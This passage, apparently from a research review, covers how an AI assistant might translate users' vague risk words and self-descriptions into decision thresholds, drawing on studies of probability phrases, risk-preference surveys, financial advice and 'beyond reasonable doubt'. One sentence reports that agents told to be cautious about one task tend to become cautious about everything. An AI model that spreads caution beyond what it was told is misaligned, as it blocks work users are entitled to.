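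Knowing a user's background would hardly help an assistant guess what number they attach to a probability word. Kucharski compared participants by age, education, country and first language, and most of the differences were tiny. Americans, for example, gave estimates about 1.03 times as high as British participants did. Some participants also reversed their answer when they saw the same pair of phrases again at the end of the comparisons, and some gave percentages that conflicted with their comparisons.

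The quiz is limited as evidence because its participants chose to take part, and most of those who gave their background were native English speakers, largely from Britain and the United States. More than half of all the estimates were also multiples of 10, so the data can't show whether people would distinguish a 7% limit from a 9% one. The break-even point in the running example falls in that range.

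People also underestimate how differently others interpret these words. Brun and Teigen (1988), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked doctors to give a range for each of 14 phrases, wide enough to contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average the ranges contained less than 65%. Auditors did worse in a later study by Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994), where ranges meant to contain 90% of colleagues' answers contained only 56%. A user who thinks "unlikely" is clear has no reason to add a number, so an assistant can't take a missing number as a sign that the user doesn't care.

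### How context changes the number

The results so far are for words shown alone or in a list. Even then, people may imagine a situation of their own, as Budescu and Wallsten note. When researchers supply the situation, the numbers change, and several of these changes matter for risk.

#### Severity and base rates

People tend to read a higher probability into the same word when the outcome is worse. For example, they take "unlikely" to mean a larger chance when it describes serious damage than when it describes minor damage. Harris and Corner (2011) found this for environmental risks, in experiments that varied the severity of an event while controlling for how common it was.

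An assistant that learned its numbers from such readings would allow a higher probability of failure for the worse outcome, when the break-even rule requires a lower one. The severity effect describes how listeners interpret a warning, so it gives no reason to think a user who accepts an "unlikely" loss of data will tolerate a higher probability than one who accepts an "unlikely" repair.

People also attach higher numbers to a probability word when the event has a high *base rate*, meaning that it normally happens often, as Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox showed in the 1980s. "A chance of snow" suggests a higher probability in December than in October. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that even weather forecasters, who are trained to pair particular phrases with particular numbers, vary as much as other people once the setting changes. So "unlikely to break" may mean something different to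 a user whose upgrades usually go smoothly than to one who has just had three failures in a row. Serious failures also tend to be rare, so severity and base rate can shift the number in opposite directions, and an assistant has no general rule for combining them.

#### Tact

Speakers soften bad news, so a doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may say that it is "possibly" malignant. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) proposed that listeners expect this, so when they hear "possibly" before something grave, they assume the speaker is being kind and raise their estimate of the probability. This would explain part of the severity effect. Patients often recognize the understatement, but those who take the words literally underestimate the probability.

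An assistant meets the same habit in the messages people write to each other. A colleague who writes that the new version of a library "might have a small issue" may be fairly sure that it will break the program but not want to offend the library's author. If the assistant takes the note literally, it will underestimate the probability of failure, even before it considers how much risk the user accepts.

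#### Direction

Probability words can also draw attention to an event happening or to it not happening. Teigen (2025) recalls an experiment in which one forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and another said it was "not quite certain" that it would. Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster meant the higher probability. But when Teigen told a separate group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds said the first forecaster had been more right. "Possible" draws attention to the event happening, so the first forecaster got credit when it did, even though most people in the first group thought that forecaster meant the lower probability.

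A phrase's direction also affects decisions. In a study that Wintle and colleagues summarize, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help as when its effect was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given the two phrases the same number. An assistant's wording can therefore influence whether a user gives it permission. It could describe an 8% risk as "There's a chance this will break your program", which encourages the user to stop, or as "It isn't certain to break your program", which encourages them to carry on.

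Users often describe a risk with words that stress that the failure may not happen, such as "unlikely", and people may agree less about what these words mean than about words like "likely". In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 21 points, against 13 for "likely" and "very likely". In Kucharski's quiz, the spreads were nearly equal, at 11 points for "unlikely" and 10 for "likely". The results may differ because Wintle and colleagues put the words into sentences from intelligence reports and the quiz didn't.

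#### Naming an outcome instead of a number

In most studies, people translate a word into a percentage. Some researchers instead show participants a range of results, such as how long the batteries in a batch lasted, and ask them to complete a sentence like "It is unlikely that the battery will last for … hours". People tend to choose extreme values. *'Unlikely' Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About 'Unlikely (20% Chance)' Outcomes?* reports a general preference for values at the high end, including values higher than any that had occurred. The preference persisted when the sentence used "unlikely (20% chance)".

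People take "unlikely" to mean about 20% when tested by one method and close to never when tested by another. A user who says "it's unlikely to wipe my files, so go ahead" may mean close to never. In that case, an assistant that used 20% would overstate the risk the user accepted, even though that figure is well replicated.

### Words for small risks

Severe outcomes need low thresholds, and ordinary words are worst at expressing low probabilities. The best evidence for this comes from surgery. In *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is Unlikely to Exist* (2022), Harris, Tran and colleagues tried to build a shared vocabulary for ear, nose and throat surgeons and their patients. They first asked 49 surgeons in training which expressions they used to describe risks. The surgeons listed 84 expressions, and 56 of these came from only one surgeon each.

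Harris and colleagues then asked 44 surgeons and 60 laypeople what numbers the ten most common expressions stood for. The laypeople gave higher numbers for all ten. A patient might therefore refuse an operation because they took "uncommon" to mean a higher risk than the surgeon intended. Wark, however, had found that the policy officers who read intelligence reports gave lower numbers than the analysts who wrote them, so no single correction will convert a speaker's number into a listener's.

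In the third experiment, laypeople saw ten probabilities from 0.01% to 60%, as numbers and as pictures, and wrote an expression for each. Harris and colleagues analysed the answers of 94 people, only 14 of whom used ten different expressions. Agreement was highest for a risk of 0.5%, which 26 people called "unlikely". Others used "unlikely" for a 20% risk, forty times as high, and just as many people called that risk "likely". The researchers had planned a fourth experiment to test the new vocabulary, but dropped it because the third did not produce a vocabulary.

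The lack of everyday words to separate very small probabilities is a more serious problem for an assistant than the spread around 20%. If a user would lose 2,000 hours to a failed upgrade, the break-even threshold is a 0.1% chance of failure. At 0.5%, which many people would call unlikely, the user loses about 8 hours on average. A user could know exactly what risk they would accept and still have no everyday word to distinguish it from one five times as large.

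"Low risk" can also be misunderstood. In 1996 Kenneth Calman, then Britain's Chief Medical Officer, proposed a scale that used "low" only for risks below 0.01% and "high" for any risk above 1%. In a later study by Berry and colleagues, students and doctors put "low risk" at about 5% to 10% and "high risk" at about 40% to 50%. If an assistant reported a "low risk" in Calman's sense and the user understood it as the study's participants did, the user would be agreeing to a risk at least five hundred times as large as the one the assistant meant.

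### Publishing a table of words and numbers

The standard remedy is to fix the meanings in advance. Kent tried this with a colleague after the Yugoslav estimate. Their first chart had eleven levels, which they found absurdly precise for their evidence, so they cut it to five levels between impossibility and certainty. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues pinned the chart to their walls, others laughed at it or objected that it gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up on making it official.

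Several organizations have since adopted their own tables, which differ. The next table compares definitions of "unlikely" and gives the average result of the upgrade in the running example if an assistant went ahead when the probability was at the top of each range. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues derived the fourth definition from the answers of ordinary Americans.

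| Who defines "unlikely" | Range | Average result at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| UK Defence Intelligence | 15–20% | 2.4 hours lost |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 0–33% | 5.3 hours lost |
| NATO | 10–40% | 6.8 hours lost |
| Ho and colleagues | 15–40% | 6.8 hours lost |
| US National Intelligence Council | 20–45% | 7.9 hours lost |

All five go well beyond the 9% at which the upgrade stops being worthwhile on average. These tables were designed to describe forecasts clearly, not to set how much risk anyone should accept. Medicine uses a conflicting scale. European guidance for medicine leaflets calls a side effect with a 9% chance of occurring "common", while the United Nations panel that reviews climate science would call an event with the same probability "very unlikely".

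#### Whether readers use the tables

David Budescu and colleagues tested the climate panel's table on members of the public, who read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities that the words meant. In one trial, the best estimates fell in the official range 21% of the time without the table, 19% with it, and 30% when the range was printed inside the sentence. In another trial, participants followed the link to the table only one time in eight.

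Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with 924 people, using the table that US intelligence agencies use. Its ranges don't overlap, unlike the climate panel's. Participants read eight sentences from intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of what each probability word meant. The researchers measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone said 1–15% for "very unlikely" and the official range was 5–20%, the ranges shared 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

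Without any guidance, the average overlap was 32%. A link to the table raised it to 39%, and a note shown when the reader hovered over the word raised it to 40%. Printing the range in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", raised it to 66%. Fewer than half of the participants who had the link opened the table, although the instructions pointed it out, and those who did averaged only 44%. "Unlikely" had the lowest overlap of the four expressions.

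The one-third figure for the unaided words may understate how many people understood them, because someone can choose a sensible number inside a range that is too wide or too narrow. People's best estimates fell in the official range 59% of the time without help and 82% of the time with the numbers in the sentence. On either measure, a company that published a glossary of its assistant's risk words could expect little benefit, since users would have even less reason to open it than paid or volunteer participants do.

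Numeric ranges may make probability words unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 people NATO's table, in some cases without its numbers, and then a forecast about 1,000 civilians in danger. Among those who saw the full table, 40% of best estimates fell in the right range when the forecast used only a word, compared with 69% when it gave the range, with or without the word. With words alone, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, partly because nearly a quarter of participants answered exactly 50%. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people don't translate such words into quantities at all.

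Other results on combining words with numbers are mixed. In a study of cancer treatment that Mandel and Irwin cite, people overestimated side effects far more when a word such as "common" accompanied the number. But in the experiments with "unlikely (20% chance)", people made more accurate estimates from the combination than from the number alone. There is good evidence that an assistant should include a number when it describes a risk, but it is unclear whether it should keep the word too.

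#### Tables built from ordinary usage

Another approach is to ask people what the words mean and build the table from their answers. Ho and colleagues averaged the membership functions of several hundred Americans for "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". A membership function is a curve showing how well a word fits each probability, and they put the boundary between neighbouring words where the averaged curves crossed. "Very unlikely" then covered 0–15%, compared with 0–10% in the climate panel's table, and "very likely" began at 75% instead of 90%.

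Ho and colleagues checked the new table against answers from British and Australian participants. Its ranges contained 45% to 50% of the participants' best estimates. The climate panel's ranges contained only 25% to 27%, even though participants had been able to consult the panel's table. The researchers did the same for intelligence work. A table based on answers from 34 Canadian analysts matched 79% of the judgements of 27 British analysts, while the official American table matched 53% and the official British table 56%.

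This is the strongest case for a table, but it doesn't show that publishing one would improve anyone's understanding. The new ranges describe existing usage better, but nobody in these tests saw the new tables. Some of the ranges are also wider than the official ones, so estimates are more likely to fall inside them. Even so, about half of the public's estimates fell outside the ranges in a table built from the public's own answers. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no universal table and that each field should derive its own, since "unlikely" may mean something different for a painkiller and for an experimental drug. By that argument, software upgrades and deleted files would need separate tables.

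Several studies that Mandel and Irwin cite found that speakers prefer to give probabilities in words, while listeners prefer to receive numbers. When a user states how much risk they accept, they are the speaker and the assistant is the listener. Habits can change, however. In 2004, a Canadian intelligence unit began adding figures such as "1/10" to its probability phrases. Its analysts resisted at first, partly because the numbers looked more scientific than their judgements were, but later grew used to them.

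### Forecasts and permissions

Nearly all of this research concerns forecasts. Someone says that an event is unlikely, and the participant estimates what probability the speaker has in mind. A user who says "I'm fine with it if it's unlikely to break" is setting a condition for action. They may have chosen the word with the 20-hour repair in mind, or they may mean only "go ahead unless you expect trouble". Forecasting experiments can't show which they meant. Legal phrases such as "beyond reasonable doubt" are more similar to the user's statement, because they also set a condition for acting. An assistant built on a language model also interprets the words in its own way, which needs to be tested separately.

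Researchers have hardly studied the vaguest statements. "I'm fine with it" contains no probability word to translate, and "some risk" contains only a word for an amount. The nearest evidence comes from the questions about amounts in Wark's survey. More than a quarter of respondents declined to give any range for "few" or "several", and 47% declined for "considerable". For "many", the most common answer was 10 to 1,000. Wark did test "some slight chance", which most analysts put near 10%, but the word "slight" probably accounts for much of that agreement.

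Researchers could test this directly by asking people to describe in their own words what risk they would accept, then offering them a series of upgrades with known stakes and chances of failure. The highest chance of failure each person accepted would show what their description meant in practice. Repeating the series with a larger possible loss would show whether "some risk" means a lower chance of failure when the stakes are higher.

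## Surveys of what people mean by their own risk tolerance

A user who says "I'm OK with some risk" is describing themselves as well as giving permission. Psychologists and economists have collected many such self-descriptions and compared them with the same people's choices when gambling for money. Their results can help a designer decide how much an assistant should infer from a user's self-description, and whether it would learn more from a short test.

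### Three ways to measure a risk attitude

The simplest method is a single question, which researchers call the general risk question. People rate themselves from 0 to 10 on whether they are "generally a person who is fully prepared to take risks" or try to avoid them. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2011) used the question in a survey of about 22,000 Germans.

A longer survey is the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, which Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz published in 2002. In the current version, people rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 activities. These include white-water rafting when the river is high in spring, riding without a seatbelt, having an affair, and choosing an enjoyable but less secure career. The activities cover five areas of life: ethics, money, health and safety, social life, and recreation.

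Economists usually prefer to measure risk tolerance by watching people choose rather than by asking them about it. Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002) gave participants a list of ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and lottery B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, each lottery has a 10% chance of paying its larger prize. This chance rises by 10 percentage points in each row, so B gradually becomes the better bet. A person who cares only about the average payoff picks A in the first four rows and B from the fifth onwards, while a more cautious person switches later.

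In principle, an assistant could turn the switching row into a decision threshold by assuming that the person follows Buchak's theory and that their risk function raises every probability to the same power. The table shows the thresholds that three switching rows would then imply for the running example, where the user stands to gain 2 hours or lose 20.

| First row where the person picks B | Average payoff of A in that row | Average payoff of B in that row | Implied threshold for the upgrade |
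|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | $1.72 | $1.23 | 13–17% chance of failure |
| Row 5 | $1.80 | $1.98 | 8–10% |
| Row 7 | $1.88 | $2.73 | 4–6% |

The calculation only works if people have the same attitude to risk in a $2 lottery and a software upgrade, and their attitude often differs even between two lotteries. So it may not be as big an improvement as it looks over a self-rating of 6 out of 10, which doesn't correspond to any probability.

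### Steady self-ratings and unsteady gambles

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues had 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were self-ratings, including the general risk question and DOSPERT. Others recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The rest were lotteries and games, most played for real money. In one game, each pump of a virtual balloon earned more but could burst it.

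The lotteries and games had an average correlation of only 0.08 with one another and 0.06 with the self-ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlations would be much higher if all these measures captured one underlying attitude, because people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the others. When Frey and colleagues ranked participants by their average position across the games, the result looked almost the same as if they had ranked people at random in each game.

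*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) examined six of the games more closely, using results from the same 1,507 people. The balloon game classed none of them as risk-seeking, while a card game classed 79% that way. Only 13% landed in the same category in all six games, compared with about 9% when the researchers shuffled the results at random. Correlations between people's rankings in different games ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. More elaborate models of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities didn't reveal a hidden consistency either.

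Self-ratings did better, mainly because people gave similar answers when asked again. Frey and colleagues retested 109 participants after six months. Participants' scores on a general factor, calculated from what the measures had in common, had a correlation of 0.85 between the two tests. This factor reflected self-ratings and reported behaviour, and had almost nothing to do with the games.

A much larger analysis supports the same conclusion. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined long-running surveys covering 358 measures and 579,114 people. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error. The table compares their results with those of Frey and colleagues.

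| | Self-rated willingness | Reported risky behaviour | Lotteries and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with measures of the same kind (Frey and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Correlation with own score six months later (Frey and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Correlation with measures of the same kind (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

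Correlations between different kinds of measure were about 0.1 or lower in the larger analysis. Random error explains little of this weak agreement. Frey and colleagues found a wide gap between self-ratings and games even after correcting for it. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. They question whether the three kinds of measure capture the same thing.

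Another possible explanation, which Frey and colleagues acknowledge, is that the prizes were too small for participants to care about. Self-ratings might also agree with one another only because people repeat a flattering picture of themselves. As evidence against this second explanation, Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which reports from people who knew the participants correlated at about 0.5 with self-ratings and only 0.1 with laboratory tasks.

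Lotteries pose a further problem for an assistant, because it would probably not pay out real money. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe how Holt and Laury compared real payoffs with imaginary ones. People were more cautious when the money was real, and they became more cautious as the real stakes rose, but not as the imaginary stakes did. A user who answers a hypothetical question about losing 2,000 hours may therefore sound bolder than they would be with their own database at risk.

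### What people have in mind when they rate themselves

An assistant can use a stable self-rating only if it knows which risks the person had in mind. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked 3,493 people in Germany the general risk question, then asked what they had been thinking of when they answered. The most common subjects were investments (418 mentions), relationships (399), traffic (332) and careers (321). Gambling, the usual subject of laboratory tests, came up only 59 times.

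Most people said they had thought about their own experience and behaviour, and only a minority compared themselves with others. They mostly recalled risks they had chosen to take. Among those who named a recognizable risk, 53% clearly described one they had taken and only 2% one they had avoided. Avoided risks may be harder to remember. People also seldom mentioned harms that build up slowly, such as those from smoking.

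A user who tells an assistant "I'm a pretty risk-tolerant person" may be thinking of a career change or a motorcycle. Neither is much like a software library upgrade, where the assistant carries out the action and the user may not notice the damage for days. If the user says "some risk is fine" about a particular upgrade, the statement is just as vague, but it is at least about the upgrade.

Arslan and colleagues also had nine people estimate how each participant had answered the general risk question. These readers saw only the participant's short description of their risks, typically about ten words long. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.27 with the real answers. That is a good result from so little text, but an assistant that judged a user's attitude from one or two remarks would often be wrong. The readers also treated vague answers as a sign of caution, although vagueness didn't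 predict a lower rating, and an assistant could easily misread "some risk is fine" in the same way.

Steiner, Frey and Seitz (2020), in *Through the Window of My Mind*, asked people to list the considerations behind their self-ratings. These lists predicted the ratings better than participants' social and demographic characteristics did. The University of Basel's *How do people render self-reports of their willingness to take risks?* reports that changes in what a person listed were also associated with changes in their rating. These findings suggest that people base their ratings on fairly consistent evidence about themselves, and that an assistant could learn more from a user's reasons than from their age or occupation.

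Arslan and colleagues think the vagueness of the general risk question may be a strength, because it lets each person draw on the memories that are most revealing for them. Someone's list might include "buying a horse and never telling your partner", which no standard questionnaire would cover. This argument is about ranking people from cautious to bold, but an assistant needs to know the level of risk at which a user would stop. Letting people choose their own memories makes that harder to work out, since one person's rating of 7 may refer to divorce and another's to cycling.

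The ratings also don't show what people mean by risk. Steiner (2021) notes in *Establishing Construct Validity* that the measures used in this research don't clearly distinguish between the probability of a loss, its size and the variability of the outcomes. The five readings of "some risk is fine" would therefore differ just as much if the user had said "I'm a 7" instead.

### Willingness and capacity in financial advice

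Financial advisers have long had to turn vague statements about risk into decisions for their clients. Pedroni and colleagues note that the European Commission requires financial institutions to find out clients' preferences about risk, their risk profile and the purpose of the investment. Firms usually do this by asking clients what level of risk they prefer, either in general or for a described investment. This is quick and cheap, but it only ranks clients by risk preference and doesn't give a number that a firm could use to predict what a client would accept in a new situation.

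Advisers distinguish between a client's willingness to take risks and their capacity to bear losses. Lurtz, who teaches the psychology of financial planning at Kansas State University, describes willingness, or "tolerance", as subjective. It depends on a client's personality, past experiences and feelings about uncertainty. Capacity depends on facts such as income, insurance and how fast the client is drawing down their savings. A client with modest savings may be willing to take risks but unable to afford a loss, while a wealthy client may worry about a loss that would never affect their plans.

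Software users differ in the same way. One user may feel relaxed about a 20-hour repair despite a deadline in two days, while another may hate any chance of failure despite having a full backup and a free month. A user who says "I'm fine with some risk" expresses willingness but reveals little about their capacity. The assistant can sometimes check capacity by looking for a backup or a deadline, and it may find a problem the user has forgotten. That would be a good reason to tell the user, but not to conclude that they never accepted the risk.

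Lurtz cites work by the adviser Nick Carr, who distinguishes five other things from risk tolerance and capacity: how risky something feels at the moment, how well the client understands the risk, how they behave under stress, how much risk they need to take to reach their goals, and which kinds of risk attract them. These can conflict. A client who agrees to a high-risk portfolio while markets are calm may panic and sell when they fall. Similarly, a user who approves an upgrade on a quiet afternoon may be furious when it fails during a demonstration.

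A questionnaire score can hide these conflicts behind what Lurtz calls an "illusion of clarity". Clients who score as able to handle a fall but then react badly to one may lose confidence in the adviser and in themselves. Lurtz recommends treating the score as the start of a conversation, and asking clients how they behaved in past downturns instead of how they imagine they would react to a 20% fall. This is a practitioner's advice, not a trial result, but it fits the evidence that hypothetical choices predict real ones poorly. An assistant could similarly ask what the user did the last time an upgrade broke something.

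Labels for portfolios can be as vague as clients' descriptions of themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an investment firm's illustration in which the "moderate" portfolio held 60% of its money in shares and had a maximum loss of 32%. Someone who thinks of themselves as moderate might choose it for its name without expecting to lose almost a third of their savings. The firm printed the loss beside the name, so clients at least had a chance to notice the mismatch.

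### A few risk classes instead of a detailed profile

Clatterbuck and colleagues use this research to ask how a developer could fit an agent to its user's risk attitude. They compare three ways for the agent to learn:

- It can imitate choices the user has actually made.
- It can follow a description in words, such as an instruction to book a restaurant and "be risk averse".
- It can infer the user's preferences from how they rate or compare options, which in practice often means hypothetical lotteries.

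People's choices between lotteries are too noisy to rely on for measuring their risk tolerance. A detailed model built from these choices would fit the noise and predict the user's real decisions badly. A better theory of risk wouldn't solve this, because different theories fit different people, and the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

Some researchers consider real choices a more valid measure of risk tolerance, especially when these are of the same kind as the ones the agent will make. An investment agent could study a client's past trades, for instance. But such records often leave out the options the person rejected, and an agent may infer a preference when the user never looked at the alternatives. People also regret some of the risks they take. In the survey by Arslan and colleagues, participants who had taken risks in traffic said in 14% of cases that the risk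 hadn't been worth it. An agent that copied a user's record exactly would also copy the choices the user regrets.

General self-reports are less detailed than either of these, but Clatterbuck and colleagues judge them more reliable than lotteries. They therefore propose asking the general risk question and sorting users into five classes by their answers. Their example is an agent that plans trips to the airport for international flights. It has users who answer 0 or 1 arrive six hours early, those who answer 4 to 6 three hours early, and those who answer 9 or 10 one hour early. The agent can then adjust to the user's feedback within that area. They predict that matching users to ready-made classes may work better than learning a profile from scratch, but they haven't tested this and call for more research.

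The proposal makes sense because a lottery test that ranks the same people differently when repeated is too unreliable for choosing between a 4.7% threshold and a 5.2% one. But the general risk question has weaknesses too, and the most serious is that people's attitudes to risk vary from one area of life to another.

#### How far one attitude carries over

Dohmen and colleagues also asked people to rate their willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health, careers and money. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that the correlations between areas were about 0.5, and that a single underlying dimension accounted for about 60% of the variation. So an agent that knows a user is willing to take career risks can guess their willingness to take financial risks better than chance, but will often be wrong.

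*Beyond money* opens by asking whether an adviser should steer a retirement saver towards riskier assets because she enjoys skydiving. It found that people's attitudes outside economic life help to predict their financial decisions. However, *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries* cites a study by Hanoch and colleagues in which extreme-sports enthusiasts were not especially prone to financial or health risks. These results suggest that skydiving is weak evidence of how much risk someone would accept in their investments, and presumably even weaker evidence of how much they would accept in their software.

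The best evidence on sorting people into classes supports only part of the proposal. *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference* (Frey, Duncan and Weber, 2020) analysed the DOSPERT answers of 3,123 American adults and found four profiles that described 66% of them. The "cautious" avoided risk in most areas, and the "daredevils" sought it in most. But "recreational adventurers" were bold in sport and otherwise rather cautious, while "financial gamblers" were bold with money and careful about their health. A general willingness to take risks accounted for 38% of the variation the statistical model explained, and attitudes to specific areas accounted for the rest.

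A small number of classes may therefore be enough for most people, although a third of the sample fitted none of the four profiles well. Unlike the five classes proposed by Clatterbuck and colleagues, these profiles don't fall on a single scale from cautious to bold. Sorting people by the general risk question would probably give a financial gambler an investment agent that takes too little risk and a health agent that takes too much.

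Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) cast more doubt on the general question in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*. They surveyed 760 people about how often they took various everyday risks. General risk preference predicted this frequency when considered alone, but it no longer helped once the researchers accounted for impulsivity, the desire for thrills and attitudes to specific kinds of risk. Attitudes to health and social risks still helped predict it, but attitudes to career, recreational and safety risks did not.

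This result is of limited use to assistants. Impulsive people may smoke or drive too fast without approving of it, so how often they take risks doesn't show what they would authorize. An assistant also usually won't have a personality test to use instead of the general question. But Asp and colleagues found that attitudes to health and social risks best predicted behaviour in those same areas, which is a reason to ask about the work at hand.

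A coding assistant would probably do better to ask something like "How careful should I be with changes to this project?" than to ask about the user's life in general. Clatterbuck and colleagues likewise recommend methods that are specific to an area and close to the real decision, and they say an agent shouldn't apply what it learns about a user's investments to their health. Nobody has worked out where such boundaries lie in software. A user's attitude to upgrading a library may or may not carry over to deleting old files or messaging clients, and DOSPERT has no items about any of these.

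Even a well-chosen class needs a number before an assistant can act on it. In the airport example, the user's answer puts them in the second-boldest class, but someone else decided that this class means arriving two hours early. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers could take such values from expert judgement or from data about the available options. Similarly, if a coding assistant had five classes, a user's self-rating could show that their threshold should be higher than a more cautious user's, but not whether it should be 10% or 20%.

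The classes also depend on users answering a question they may never see. Most will just mention in passing that some risk is fine, and Clatterbuck and colleagues knew of no research on how people express risk attitudes in ordinary language. They add that models tend to apply instructions too broadly, so an agent told to be cautious about one booking might become cautious about everything.

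## Law and medicine, where words already serve as thresholds

In criminal law, jurors should convict only if the evidence proves guilt "beyond reasonable doubt". This phrase sets a threshold for the probability of guilt, much as "I'm fine with it if it's unlikely to break" sets one for the probability of failure. Medicine has no equivalent phrase, but doctors often need to know how much risk a patient will accept for a given benefit. Researchers in both fields have tried to measure these thresholds, and their results depend heavily on how they ask the question.

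### The number behind "beyond reasonable doubt"

Legal scholars often put the intended standard of proof for a criminal conviction at about 90%. They base this on the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

To see what people take the phrase to mean, Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, compared the answers of about 350 American judges, 69 people on jury duty and 88 sociology students. The judges answered by post. The jurors and students listened to a recording of a homicide trial and discussed it in groups before answering. Participants said how likely it must be that a defendant committed the act before they would convict. They also put a number on "preponderance of the evidence", the American civil standard, which legally means more likely than not. The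 table converts their answers from a ten-point scale to percentages.

| | Judges | Jurors | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for "beyond a reasonable doubt" | 89% | 79% | 89% |
| Share who said 100% | 31% | 36% | 34% |
| Average for "preponderance of the evidence" | 61% | 77% | 76% |

The averages for judges and students are close to Blackstone's figure, but individual answers varied widely. About a third of each group wanted complete certainty, which no trial can provide. At the other extreme, 11 of the 69 jurors would have convicted at 50% or less. Jurors also barely distinguished the criminal standard from the civil one.

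Later surveys found a similar spread among judges. In the late 1970s Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, asked the judges of his district what probability "beyond a reasonable doubt" meant to them. The nine who gave a number ranged from 76% to 95%. A 1981 survey of 171 federal judges from across the country found an average of 90%, though 21 of them said 100%.

Under American law, the standard for conviction doesn't vary with the crime. Judges mostly kept to this, with a median of 92% for murder and 87% for petty larceny, but the jurors' medians were 95% and 75%. The jurors may have thought that a wrongful conviction for murder is much worse than one for a minor theft. But it is also worse to acquit a murderer than a petty thief, and a threshold based on average results depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other. A user who becomes more cautious about a bigger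 upgrade could similarly overlook that it would also save more time.

Asking for a number may change the decision. Before the group discussion, Simon and Mahan had half of the participants go straight to a verdict, while the rest first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act. Among jurors, 51% of those who went straight to a verdict said guilty, compared with 38% of those who estimated first. Among students, the figures were 20% and 9%. Each group had only 32 to 44 people, so chance could explain much of the difference, but the same pattern appeared when participants voted again after the discussion. If the effect is real, an assistant that asks for a percentage may make its user more cautious.

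The jurors who estimated the probability of guilt before giving a guilty verdict put it at 68% on average. But jurors later said they would need an average of 79% to convict. Some of them were probably ready to convict with less certainty than they claimed to require.

### How a definition changes the threshold

Many American courts try to narrow the disagreement by defining "reasonable doubt" for jurors. Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, tested two definitions on employees of a British pharmaceutical company. One describes proof that would make a reasonable person "willing to act" in the most important affairs of life, and the other describes doubt that would make such a person "hesitate to act".

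Fifty people read each definition. Each gave a single number and rated how well every percentage from 0 to 100, in steps of five, fitted the definition. These ratings produced a membership function for each person, as in the research on words such as "unlikely".

| | Proof that makes people willing to act | Doubt that makes people hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Average single number | 89% | 40% |
| Standard deviation of that number | 8 points | 28 points |
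| Average percentage that fits best | 95% | 79% |
| Average lowest percentage that fits at all | 41% | 19% |

The courts have generally preferred the definition based on doubt and hesitation, although it produced much lower numbers and much more disagreement. Dhami and colleagues conclude that this definition would probably lead to more wrongful convictions. They also swapped the words around in two artificial definitions and found that "doubt" lowered the numbers most.

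However, the question may have exaggerated the difference. It repeated the wording of each definition, so people who read about doubt said how much doubt would make them hesitate to find someone guilty. Dhami and colleagues treat an answer of 40% as a threshold of 40%, but it could mean a 40% doubt, which leaves a 60% chance of guilt. In that case, the definition based on doubt would still set a lower standard, though the gap between the two averages would be 29 points instead of 49.

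A user could create the same confusion by telling an assistant to "go ahead if you're confident" one day and "stop if you have doubts" the next. The user may mean the same threshold both times, while the assistant looks for strong evidence of safety the first time and for a substantial worry the second.

People's best-fitting percentage was also higher on average than their single number, and the two had a correlation of only 0.5. Dhami and colleagues suggest that the single number is the lowest probability at which someone would convict, while the best-fitting percentage is the clearest example of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most people's ranges were also very wide. Even with the better definition, the percentages that fitted to some degree covered 59 percentage points on average.

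Other definitions have had modest benefits. *Effects of Judicial Instructions and Juror Characteristics* (Mueller-Johnson, Dhami and Lundrigan, 2017) compared telling people they must be "sure" of guilt, telling them they must be "firmly convinced", and leaving "beyond reasonable doubt" undefined. "Sure" reduced the differences between people, and people said "firmly convinced" made more sense to them. Neither definition made them more confident about applying the standard.

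### Stated and inferred thresholds

Researchers can also work out a threshold without asking people for a probability. They ask people how good or bad each possible outcome of a trial would be, then calculate the probability of guilt at which convicting and acquitting are equally good on average. This is the break-even calculation from the upgrade example, with a wrongful conviction in place of a failed upgrade.

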